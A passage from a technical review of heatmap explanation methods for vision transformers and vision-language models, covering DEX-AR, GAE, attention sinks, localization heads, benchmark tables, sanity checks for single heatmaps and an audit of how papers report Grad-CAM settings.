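This also differs from the original Grad-CAM, which averages the gradients over the image and clamps after summing the channels. If two features of a patch have products of 5 and −4, the baseline gives the patch a heat of 5, although their sum is 1. The Attn×Grad baseline is closer to attention-map Grad-CAM. It applies entrywise weighting to the same per-layer logits as DEX-AR and sums over the heads, layers and answer tokens.

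Bousselham and colleagues removed pixels from 5,000 ImageNet images in steps of 10% and tracked the model's perplexity, which is higher when the model assigns a lower probability to the correct answer. They also compared the maps with object outlines from PASCAL VOC, choosing the threshold with the highest IoU for each image.

| Heatmap for LLaVA-1.5 | Hottest first (higher is better) | Coldest first (lower is better) | IoU | Heat inside objects | Seconds per image |
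|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 2.17 | 1.01 | 19.10 | 16.00% | 0.45 |
| Grad-CAM on hidden states | 1.43 | 1.10 | 28.90 | 19.30% | 0.66 |
| Attention times gradient | 1.94 | 1.00 | 24.20 | 26.60% | 0.65 |
| GAE | 2.06 | 1.03 | 21.01 | 17.10% | 6.20 |
| DEX-AR | 2.31 | 0.96 | 36.34 | 27.75% | 0.71 |

DEX-AR is best on all four quality measures, though attention times gradient comes close in the share of heat inside objects. Raw attention ranks second when the hottest pixels are removed first but has the lowest IoU. On question answering, the methods score almost the same. If removing pixels had no effect, the area under the perplexity curve would be 0.9, because the test stops once 90% of the image is removed. DEX-AR scored 0.93 on the VQAv2 questions with the hottest pixels removed first, so perplexity hardly rose on average.

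DEX-AR's advantage is also less consistent on PaliGemma. There, Grad-CAM on hidden states had more heat inside the objects (26.95% against 20.43%) and did slightly better when the coldest pixels were removed first (0.87 against 0.90). DEX-AR's IoU was still one point higher.

The clamping and the per-layer logits both improved IoU on LLaVA. The version with neither, which used only the last layer, had an IoU of 24.54. Clamping alone raised it to 33.05, per-layer logits alone to 31.56, and both together to 36.34. On PaliGemma, all four versions scored between 22.83 and 23.55.

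DEX-AR can also separate repeated words because it uses gradients from each generation step. In the sentence "A gray cat is sitting next to an orange cat", it highlighted a different animal for each "cat". A method called TAM compares the word with the stored vectors of the image tokens. Because causal attention keeps those vectors fixed during generation, TAM starts with the same map for both uses of "cat" and has to separate them in later processing.

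The failures are harder to interpret. Maps for boats covered the sky and water, and LLaVA's map for a train covered the tracks. Bousselham and colleagues suggest that the models learned these associations from their training data. The heatmap method could also have caused the errors, so their explanation would need to be tested, for example by removing the tracks from the image.

### Visual attention sinks

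Much of the recent work on attention in large vision-language models doesn't use gradients. *See What You Are Told* (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that a few image tokens in LLaVA-1.5-7B received strong attention from every text token. These image tokens stayed in the same places, mostly in the background, whether the word was "knife" or "cup". Their hidden states had extreme values in the same two dimensions as the beginning-of-sequence token, a well-known attention sink.

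When Kang and colleagues blocked text tokens from attending to these image tokens, performance hardly changed, while blocking the same number of random image tokens caused a clear drop. The sinks also contributed little to the residual stream once the value vectors were taken into account. This makes them similar to the null sinks in vision encoders, so entrywise gradient weighting should suppress them better than pooled weighting. DEX-AR's maps did suppress such spots, but the evidence is a set of example pictures.

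The patches that act as sinks in the language model may differ from those that do so in the image encoder. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026) reports that the language model largely ignores the encoder's high-norm tokens and that its own sinks begin acting as sinks after layer 2. Removing the encoder's sinks may therefore leave the language model's sinks in the heatmap.

*Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* later compared six ways of detecting these sinks on ten models. The only one that worked measures how closely an image token's key matches the key of the text sink. Kang and colleagues' method, which looks for extreme values in particular dimensions, may therefore be unreliable in other models.

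Removing a sink from the map may not remove all of its influence. *Beyond the Sink Token* (2026) finds that the direction of the sink's key also affects how image and question tokens compete with one another for attention. The pattern among the remaining patches may therefore depend partly on how their keys align with the sink's key, regardless of what the patches show.

*SAGE* (2026) reports that attention in early and late decoder layers tends to collapse onto the same image regions for every prompt, while attention in the middle layers changes with the prompt. This supports starting with a middle layer, though the finding concerns attention without gradients. A simple way to check whether a map depends on the question is to compare maps for two unrelated questions about the same image. A spot that is equally bright in both probably isn't specific to either question. *Beyond Static Cropping*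 (2026) similarly compares attention with and without the question to separate attention driven by the question from attention that is always there.

### The few heads that locate objects

LLaVA-1.5-7B has 32 layers of 32 heads, so averaging its attention combines 1,024 maps. *Visual Attention Drifts, but Anchors Hold* (2026) found that strong attention to the image was concentrated in a small subset of these heads, and that the pattern varied between layers. In *Your Large Vision-Language Model Only Needs A Few Attention Heads*, Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025) found that three heads, which they call localization heads, are enough to locate the object a phrase refers to.

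Their search uses the row of the last text token, because causal attention lets it collect information from the whole phrase. It first keeps heads that give the image a large share of this row, at least 0.24 in LLaVA-1.5-7B. It then marks all patches with above-average attention, groups neighbouring ones into connected regions and computes the spatial entropy

$$H=-\sum_i P_i\log P_i,$$

where $P_i$ is region $i$'s share of the marked patches. One compact region gives zero, while two regions with 6 and 2 patches give about 0.56. For each of 1,000 image-text pairs, the search notes the ten heads with the lowest entropy. The heads that appear most often become the localization heads. The first two layers are left out because early layers are known to behave differently.

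Adding up the smoothed maps of three such heads in LLaVA-1.5-7B located 86.5% of the objects in the RefCOCO validation set. An object counted as located if the predicted box overlapped the human-drawn one by at least half. GroundVLP located 65.0%, and Shikra-7B, which was trained for this task, located 87.0%. In a segmentation test with LLaVA-1.5-7B, the score rose from 70.3 with one head to 74.2 with three, then fell to 65.4 with five.

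Choosing heads separately for each image was much less accurate than using a fixed set (67.4% versus 87.2% for LLaVA-1.5-13B). A compact region may be the wrong one, and a single bright sink also has an entropy of zero. Averaging over many pairs doesn't by itself exclude sinks, since they are bright in every image. Kang and colleagues therefore also compared the heads' maps with human masks, and the heads chosen most often tended to match the masks best.

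A fixed set of heads may still not suit every phrase. *Structural Self-Teaching for Compositional Generation in Unified Multimodal Models* (2026) reports that different heads ground different phrases in the same image, so its method scores the heads for each phrase and combines them with soft weights.

As with BLIP, the output may not depend on a head that locates an object. *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision* (2026) tested this by ranking heads by their attention to image tokens inside the correct box and disabling the top 20, about 2% of all heads. Grounding accuracy fell by up to 80 percentage points, while disabling 20 random heads had almost no effect. This is better evidence of a causal role than the shape of an attention map, but it applies only to the heads selected in that study and to locating objects.

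### Getting the weights and gradients

Many fast attention implementations, such as FlashAttention, compute the output in blocks and never store the full attention map, so requesting the attention weights may return nothing or cause an error. Switching to the standard implementation makes the maps available but uses more memory. For 700 tokens, the 1,024 maps of LLaVA-1.5-7B hold about 500 million attention weights, which take 1 GB at two bytes each, and their gradients take another 1 GB. For 3,000 tokens, the attention weights alone take about 18 GB.

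A heatmap needs only one row per head, so the program can avoid storing the full attention maps. It can save the queries, keys and values, compute the softmax for the chosen row, and get that row's gradients from the earlier formula $G_{qi}=(\partial y/\partial o_q)\cdot v_i$. The only gradient it has to store is the one with respect to the head's output.

Functions that generate text usually switch off gradients to save memory, but Grad-CAM needs them. The solution is to generate the answer first, then run the prompt and answer through the model once with gradients switched on. The causal mask prevents earlier positions from depending on later words, so the predictions match those made during generation, apart from rounding. Each word's map still needs its own backward pass.

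Explaining long answers can be slow. *FastRM* (Ben-Melech Stan, Aflalo and colleagues, 2024) reports that GAE maps for LLaVA-1.5-7B took about 15 seconds for 10 output tokens and 14 minutes for 100. The paper also trains a small network to predict the highest-scoring patches from the final hidden states, and this network handled 100 tokens in 0.35 seconds. Its maps did slightly worse than GAE's in a pixel-removal test. Because the network imitates GAE, its maps could be wrong on a new kind of image even where GAE would work.

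### Merged patches, tiles and separators

LLaVA's projection keeps one token per patch. Other models use a resampler, such as BLIP-2's Q-Former, which replaces the patches with fewer tokens that each combine information from multiple patches. *Paying More Attention to Image* (2024) notes that these tokens are hard to trace back to patches, so it shows attention maps only for LLaVA and Shikra. If resampled tokens are reshaped into a grid, their positions in the grid don't match positions in the image. The user can instead take the map from the resampler's cross-attention or from the image encoder.

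Merging neighbouring patches is easier to handle. If a model cuts a 448-pixel image into 14-pixel patches and joins each 2 × 2 group, its 32 × 32 patches become 16 × 16 tokens, and each heatmap cell is 28 pixels wide. The program should take the grid's height and width from the model's image processor, since 256 tokens could also form 8 rows of 32.

Some models cut a large image into tiles and add a small version of the whole image. Suppose there are four tiles of 24 × 24 tokens in a 2 × 2 arrangement, stored one after another. Their 2,304 values fit a 48 × 48 grid, but a direct reshape spreads the first tile across the top 12 rows. The program has to reshape each tile to 24 × 24 before joining them. The small version covers the same regions as the tiles, so its Grad-CAM values should go into a second map, or the caption should explain how the two sets of values were combined.

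Separator tokens can also distort the heatmap. If a model joins the tiles into a 48 × 48 grid of patches and adds a separator after each row, the sequence has 48 × 49 = 2,352 tokens. Keeping only the first 2,304 and reshaping them to 48 × 48 shifts each row one cell further than the row above, so the heatmap slants. Reshaping all 2,352 tokens into 48 rows of 49 and dropping the last column puts every patch in its correct position.

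## Testing, reporting and reading a heatmap

A heatmap can locate the object correctly but misidentify what the model used, or vice versa. A localization test compares the heatmap with boxes or outlines that people drew. A faithfulness test alters the highlighted parts of the input and measures how the model's output changes.

### Localization and faithfulness

The simplest localization test is the pointing game, which counts how often the hottest point of the heatmap lies inside the object. If objects cover 40% of the image area on average, random points score about 40%. A fixed point at the centre of every image usually does better, because photographers tend to centre their subject. It makes a good baseline because it uses neither the image nor the model. Overlap measures such as mIoU use more of the map, but the result depends on the threshold that turns the heatmap into a mask.

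Most faithfulness tests, like those for Grad-ECLIP and GAE, are deletion or insertion tests, which remove or add parts of the image in order of their heatmap values.

Suppose that a classifier's score for "boat" gets 1 point when the hull is visible and 3 points when the water is visible, while the sail and the sky add nothing. Two heatmaps of the same photograph then do very differently in the two kinds of test:

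| | Hull | Sail | Water | Sky | Hottest point on the boat | Score after deleting the 0, 1, 2 and 3 hottest patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0 | Yes | 4, 3, 3, 0 |
| Map B | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | No | 4, 1, 0, 0 |

Map A would make a good outline of the boat, but it doesn't show that this classifier relies mostly on water. Map B shows that reliance and fails the pointing game because of it.

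Deletion covers patches with grey squares, which makes the photograph unlike anything in the training data. The score may therefore fall because of the squares rather than what they cover. Deleting patches in random order shows how far the score falls when the heatmap doesn't choose the patches. With a transformer, the experimenter can also leave out the patches' tokens instead of painting over the pixels. This avoids the grey squares but gives the model a shorter sequence than it saw in training.

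### The benchmark of Chefer and colleagues

In the CVPR 2021 paper that presented their first method, Chefer and colleagues ran both kinds of test on a base-sized ViT. For faithfulness, they used the removal test that they later applied to GAE, masking between 10% and 90% of the pixels. For localization, they used 4,276 ImageNet images with outlined objects from 445 categories. They measured pixel accuracy by thresholding each heatmap at its mean value, and also reported mean average precision (mAP), which needs no threshold.

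The table includes two versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the score backwards through the network and divides it among each layer's inputs. The partial version stops at the last attention layer. All removal results are for the predicted class.

| Heatmap | Coldest first (higher is better) | Hottest first (lower is better) | Difference | Pixel accuracy | mAP | mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
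| LRP | 43.49 | 41.94 | 1.55 | 51.09 | 55.68 | 32.89 |
| Grad-CAM | 41.52 | 34.06 | 7.46 | 64.44 | 71.60 | 40.82 |
| Raw attention | 45.55 | 23.99 | 21.56 | 67.84 | 80.24 | 46.37 |
| Partial LRP | 50.49 | 19.64 | 30.85 | 76.31 | 84.67 | 57.94 |
| Rollout | 53.10 | 20.05 | 33.05 | 73.54 | 84.76 | 55.42 |
| Chefer and colleagues' method | 54.16 | 17.03 | 37.13 | 79.70 | 86.03 | 61.95 |

The difference column isn't in the original, but it helps in interpreting the other two. If a heatmap ranked the pixels at random, removing the hottest or the coldest first would have the same effect on average, so the difference would be zero. LRP's difference is barely above zero, and Grad-CAM's is much closer to zero than to rollout's.

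Some rankings depend on the measure. Rollout does better than partial LRP when the coldest pixels are removed first and, very slightly, on mAP, but partial LRP does better on the other three measures. Reporting only one measure could therefore make either method look better.

These results are now mostly of historical interest because they come from one ImageNet classifier and GAE has since improved on the removal scores. They are also weak evidence about Grad-CAM in general. The baseline was probably pooled head weighting at the last layer, and Wall and colleagues warn that a comparison with such a baseline applies only to that version of Grad-CAM.

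An ablation in the same benchmark shows how much the version matters. Chefer and colleagues used only the last attention layer but multiplied gradients entry by entry with their relevance scores. This gave an mIoU of 59.93, about 19 points above Grad-CAM's score at the same layer. The same rule applied to a layer near the input scored 39.06.

The Grad-CAM rows in the Grad-ECLIP and *DEX-AR* comparisons come from different computations, so two rows with the same label may share little beyond their use of gradients.

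### A comparison from 2026

*Disentangling Hallucinations* (Bilgiç, Caramiaux and colleagues, 2026) compares heatmaps for CLIP and SigLIP, another model with separate image and text encoders, on the same 4,276 images. Its GradCAM method weights token features from the MLP. Its AttentionCAM is clamped entrywise weighting in the last layer, averaged over heads, and its CheferCAM is GAE. For each image, the paper compares the object's outline with two maps, one for a concept that is present and one for a concept that is absent.

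They also calculated the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which measures how reliably the heat for present concepts exceeds the heat for absent ones. A score of 50 means chance performance and 100 means perfect separation.

| Heatmap | Model | mIoU, concept present | mIoU, concept absent | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM (token features) | CLIP | 44.68 | 33.83 | 65.39 |
| AttentionCAM | CLIP | 40.14 | 33.34 | 52.68 |
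| CheferCAM (GAE) | CLIP | 48.71 | 44.88 | 77.63 |
| LeGrad | CLIP | 58.66 | 40.88 | 79.62 |
| GradCAM (token features) | SigLIP | 38.69 | 34.78 | 67.07 |
| AttentionCAM | SigLIP | 50.01 | 40.00 | 80.49 |
| CheferCAM (GAE) | SigLIP | 37.66 | 36.65 | 55.47 |
| LeGrad | SigLIP | 49.51 | 37.27 | 74.42 |

Last-layer entrywise weighting is the worst of the four methods on CLIP and the best on SigLIP, in both mIoU for present concepts and AUROC. GAE drops from second place on CLIP to last on SigLIP. A user could not have relied on either model's ranking to choose a method for the other.

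An mIoU of 33 for an absent concept may be close to chance, even though it looks like substantial overlap with the wrong object. Suppose the object covers a third of the image, a random map marks half the pixels, and mIoU averages the overlap for object and background. The overlap is then 0.25 for the object and 0.4 for the background, so the mIoU is 32.5. LRP's scores in the older benchmark, an mIoU of 32.89 and a pixel accuracy of 51.09, are consistent with this calculation. GAE's mIoU of 44.88 on CLIP is more worrying because it is well above 32.5 and only four points below GAE's score for the right concept.

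This comparison has an advantage over most others because Bilgiç and colleagues did not invent any of the four methods. Their own contribution changes the text vector before a heatmap method runs. In the removal tests for Grad-ECLIP and DEX-AR, the main comparisons mostly favoured each paper's own method. But Bilgiç and colleagues measured localization and the separation of concepts, so their table doesn't show which map best identifies the evidence that CLIP or SigLIP used.

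### Checks for a single heatmap

The following checks can find many faulty heatmaps without human-drawn outlines. They suit a user who has one model and a few images and can't repeat a benchmark.

#### Change the class or the word

If an image contains a dog and a cat, the map should move when the target changes from one to the other. Raw attention and rollout ignore the target, so they can't pass this check in an image classifier. LRP does use the target, but this seems to make almost no difference in the removal test. When Chefer and colleagues replaced the predicted class with the labelled class, LRP's first score stayed at 43.49 and its second went from 41.94 to 41.93. Their own method's scores improved from 54.16 to 55.04 and from 17.03 to 16.04. The predicted and labelled classes are the same for most images, so even a method that responds well to the class can't gain much from this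 change.

The image should contain the objects named in both captions, because a map that doesn't move proves little if only one is present. In a fusion encoder, changing a word also changes the attention weights, so the user should also compare raw attention for the two captions. If raw attention moves just as much, the gradients may be adding nothing.

#### Name an absent object

When Bilgiç and colleagues drew maps for "sheep" on a photograph of a horse and a dog, the standard methods highlighted the animals. They attribute this to the geometry of the text vectors. No two ImageNet class names had perpendicular vectors, and across all 499,500 pairs, cosine similarity averaged 0.59 and was never below 0.097.

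Suppose the text vectors $t_{\text{dog}}$ and $t_{\text{cat}}$ have length one and cosine similarity $c$. Then

$$t_{\text{cat}}=c\,t_{\text{dog}}+r,$$

where $r$ is perpendicular to $t_{\text{dog}}$. If the heatmap $H$ depends linearly on the text vector, it follows that

$$H(t_{\text{cat}})=c\,H(t_{\text{dog}})+H(r).$$

For example, a photograph might have two patches, a dog and a cushion. If $c=0.6$, $H(t_{\text{dog}})=(2,-1)$ and $H(r)=(-0.4,0.9)$, the map for "cat" is $(0.8,0.3)$. This map peaks on the dog, and once the program divides each map by its maximum, the peak is as bright as the one in the map for "dog".

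The formula is exact for unclamped attention times gradient in a single layer of CLIP's image encoder, because the text affects only the final similarity. Bilgiç and colleagues extend it to methods with clamping and to GAE, which multiplies layers, but for these it can only be approximate. The formula doesn't apply to fusion encoders, where the text also changes the attention weights.

A dog may well raise CLIP's score for "cat" in an image with no cat, and a heatmap that marks the dog then explains that score correctly. Such maps have been called hallucinated explanations, which is fair if they are supposed to show where the cat is, but it is a mistake to read them as detections.

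Their remedy is to subtract from the text vector the part it shares with related concepts. With a list of such concepts from the language model Gemini 3 Flash, this raised AttentionCAM's AUROC on CLIP from 52.68 to 67.73. Averaged over nine combinations of method and model, where one of the models was an image generator, mIoU rose from 48.20 to 51.61 for present concepts and stayed almost the same for absent ones (40.12 before, 40.27 after). The correction therefore improved the outlines of present objects more than it removed heat for absent ones. It also changes the score, so the new map no longer explains the model's original similarity.

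For an ordinary check, it is enough to make maps for two objects that are absent from the image, one related to the pictured object and one unrelated. For a photograph of a dog, these could be "sheep" and "violin". The maps are easier to compare when they are all drawn on the same scale, with the model's score printed next to each. If the "violin" map still looks like the "dog" map, the word has little influence on the map.

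#### Randomize the weights

A heatmap meant to show what a model has learned should change when random numbers replace the model's learned weights. The user can first randomize only the final classifier's weights or, in CLIP, replace the text vector with a random one. This changes the gradients but not the attention weights. Then randomizing the layers as well, from the output backwards, changes both.

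Strong attention to one patch can keep a map almost the same through the first step. Suppose four patches have attention weights of 0.9, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02, and the trained classifier gives gradients of 1, 6, 2 and 1. The products are 0.9, 0.3, 0.06 and 0.02. If a random classifier gives gradients of 2, 1, 3 and 1, the products are 1.8, 0.05, 0.09 and 0.02. The peak stays on the first patch because it depends more on attention than on the class.

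A random gradient may also be negative, and clamping then removes the peak, so one random draw isn't enough. Averaging the rank correlations between the original map and each of, say, ten randomized ones gives a fairer result. If a map still follows the object after every layer has random weights, edges or image layout probably explain its shape.

#### Remove the highlighted attention

Users can test entrywise weighting by setting an attention weight to zero after the softmax and comparing the actual change in the score with the predicted one. The head in the earlier example has attention weights (0.6, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1) and gradients (4, −2, −1, −1), so zeroing the first weight should change the score by about −0.6 × 4 = −2.4.

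The alternative is to block the patch before the softmax by setting its dot product to minus infinity. The other weights then grow to fill the gap, and the first-order prediction becomes

$$\Delta y\approx-\frac{A_i}{1-A_i}\Big(G_i-\sum_jA_jG_j\Big).$$

For the first patch this is −(0.6/0.4) × (4 − 1.8) = −3.3. Each measured change should be compared with the prediction for the same removal, because only the first removal tests the heatmap's values. The second tests a change that the attention mechanism could make, and it doesn't depend on where the network stores its biases. The difference can be large in practice, as it was for the null sinks that Fesser and colleagues tested.

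The user can remove each of the ten hottest entries one at a time, rerunning the model each time, then do the same with ten random entries and plot the measured changes against the predicted ones. If the points lie near the diagonal, the heatmap is a good local estimate for that image. If the measured changes are much smaller than predicted, later layers may have compensated. If they are much larger, the score may be in a flat region, as in the earlier hyperbolic tangent example.

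Removing all ten together is also useful, because two patches with the same evidence can each seem dispensable when removed alone. All of these runs leave the patch in the image, so the check complements pixel deletion but doesn't replace it.

#### Change one setting

Rerunning the code with the next layer or another head rule shows how much the heatmap depends on these settings. The user can measure this by counting how many of the 20 hottest cells two 14 × 14 maps share. Two unrelated maps would share about 2 cells (20 × 20/196). If the maps share 15, the location of the heat is fairly robust, but with only 3 in common, the caption should say that the result holds only for the named layer and rule.

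The terrier maps of Wall and colleagues and the ablation of Chefer and colleagues suggest that large differences between maps are common. A difference doesn't show which map is wrong, since two layers may do different things. Maps can also agree and still be wrong, because an attention sink can be bright under many settings.

### Choosing settings on other images

The rule against choosing a layer by eye also applies when a check leads the user to change a setting. Even if the user compares many settings on separate images, the best result may be due to chance.

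Suppose a user tries 12 layers with two head rules on 100 images, and each of the 24 settings would score 50% in the pointing game given unlimited images. With 100 images, each score has a standard error of 5 points. If the errors were independent, the best setting would score about 60% by luck. Tested on another 200 images, that setting would probably score closer to 50%.

Thresholds need the same care. The IoU scores for DEX-AR use the best threshold for each image. They are useful for comparing maps, but too optimistic for anyone who doesn't already have the correct outline to choose the threshold with. Bilgiç and colleagues chose settings that widened the gap between present and absent concepts, and the same gap appears in their results, so it would be worth confirming the gap on images they didn't use to choose the settings.

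The images on display should also follow a rule, such as the first six in the test set, including any failures.

### What published papers report

Readers can't check many published heatmaps in these ways because they can't tell how the heatmaps were made. In their August 2026 audit, Wall and colleagues measured how common this is. On April 17, 2026, they searched Google Scholar for papers from 2021 onwards that mention both Grad-CAM and vision transformers. They kept papers available through CVF Open Access (which covers conferences such as CVPR and ICCV), the NeurIPS proceedings or IEEE Access. This left about 550 candidates, which they screened by hand for papers that applied Grad-CAM or a close relative to a transformer. They added earlier works that these papers relied on for a transformer version of the method.

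The final 175 papers fall into five groups:

| How the paper supports its use of Grad-CAM | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Cites only methods made for convolutional networks | 101 | 58% |
| Justifies the adaptation or cites work that does, and says it uses it | 26 | 15% |
| Cites such work without saying that it uses the method | 18 | 10% |
| Cites only the pytorch-grad-cam software | 17 | 10% |
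| Cites nothing on Grad-CAM | 13 | 7% |

Of the 26 papers in the second group, 13 define a distinct method and the other 13 adopt one of those. Six of the 13 methods use token features and seven use attention maps.

Across the whole set, 54 papers cover vision-language models and 121 cover image-only tasks such as classification and segmentation. Most papers (135) use Grad-CAM only to produce illustrations. Another 23 use it inside a larger system, for example to propose masks or choose which patches to keep, and 17 use it for quantitative analysis. Unreported settings do more harm in these last two groups because they can change the results as well as the illustrations.

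The audit's choice of venues leaves out most work from other conferences and from medical journals, and its 2026 papers stop in April. Sorting the papers also took judgement, because many descriptions were incomplete. *Align before Fuse*, for example, appears under "visualization", although Li and colleagues also used ALBEF's heatmaps to rank boxes and published the accuracies.

The counts describe citations and written explanations, so they don't show that 101 papers used Grad-CAM wrongly. Some authors may have released code that specifies every detail. Ten papers use models that combine convolutional and transformer parts, and the original method may apply directly if the heatmap comes from a convolutional layer. Wall and colleagues didn't test whether any of the heatmaps were faithful. A fully specified heatmap can still be misleading, but readers can reproduce it and test it.

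### A checklist with one completed example

Wall and colleagues recommend that authors report the internal tensor, the layer, the score, the treatment of tokens without a location, the averaging steps and how the result is mapped back to the image. They don't accept citing the original Grad-CAM paper as a substitute. Authors who follow an earlier adaptation that leaves a detail unspecified should state what they chose.

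The table extends their list and fills it in for an ITM heatmap from ALBEF. The kind of score, the third fusion layer and the averaging over heads and text tokens come from the published method. The other entries are reasonable choices, but another user might make some of them differently.

| What to report | Completed entry |
|---|---|
| Model | ALBEF with the name of the exact checkpoint, in evaluation mode so that dropout is off |
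| Input | 384 × 384 pixels, no cropping; the full caption as given to the model |
| Tensor | Cross-attention weights after the softmax, text to image |
| Target score | Logit for "match" minus logit for "no match", not the loss |
| Layer | Third of the six fusion layers |
| Query tokens | All $M$ text tokens, including [CLS] and the end marker but not padding |
| Key tokens | The 576 patches; image [CLS] dropped |
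| Gradient rule | Entrywise weighting, negative products set to zero in each head |
| Averaging | Mean over 12 heads, then over the $M$ text tokens |
| Way back to the image | 24 × 24 grid in raster order, then bilinear enlargement |
| Scaling | Division by the maximum; the caption gives the maximum and the share of heat on the dropped column |
| Choice of settings | Layer fixed in advance from the published method; no search on the displayed images |
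| Checks | Results for a changed word, an absent object, random weights, removed attention and the fourth fusion layer |

The entries from "target score" to "averaging" translate into one formula,

$$m_j=\frac{1}{12M}\sum_{q=1}^{M}\sum_{h=1}^{12}\max\!\left(0,\;A^{(3,h)}_{qj}\,\frac{\partial(z_1-z_0)}{\partial A^{(3,h)}_{qj}}\right),\qquad j=1,\dots,576,$$

where $z_1$ and $z_0$ are the two logits and $j$ numbers the patches. A formula like this takes less space than a paragraph and settles the order of clamping and averaging. When space is short, the table can go into an appendix and the caption can name the score, layer, query tokens and rule.

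### What each kind of map can support

The wording of a claim should match the query token. The examples below assume entrywise weighting with gradients from the same row. A raw attention map would show only that the model attended to the patches, not how this affected the score.

| Map | Claim that it supports | Stronger claim | Test for the stronger claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| [CLS] to patch | "In this layer, attention from [CLS] to these patches raised the boat logit, to first order." | "The model recognized the boat from these pixels." | Change or delete the pixels |
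| Word to patch | "In this fusion layer, attention from the token 'dog' to these patches raised the matching score." | "The model knows which region 'dog' refers to." | Swap the word, and run a localization test on many images |
| Generated token to patch | "When the model predicted 'yellow', attention to these patches raised the logit for that word, given the text so far." | "The answer came from the image." | Recolour the object and ask again |

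A [CLS]-to-patch map is specific to one class or one image-text similarity. Tokens mix from layer to layer, so "the model looked at the boat" is too strong a claim, even when the heat covers the boat exactly.

Wall and colleagues point out that the meaning of a word-to-patch map depends on the whole text and the matching score. A map for "dog" in "a dog on a white bed" explains part of the image's match with that caption, not why a classifier would call the animal a dog. If the map averages over all the words, any claim based on it should refer to the whole caption. The hybrid map with head weights borrowed from [CLS] supports only a claim about where the word attended.

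A map for a generated token covers only the prediction of that token. It leaves out any evidence the model had already taken from the image while processing earlier words, so a weak map for "yellow" doesn't prove that the model guessed.
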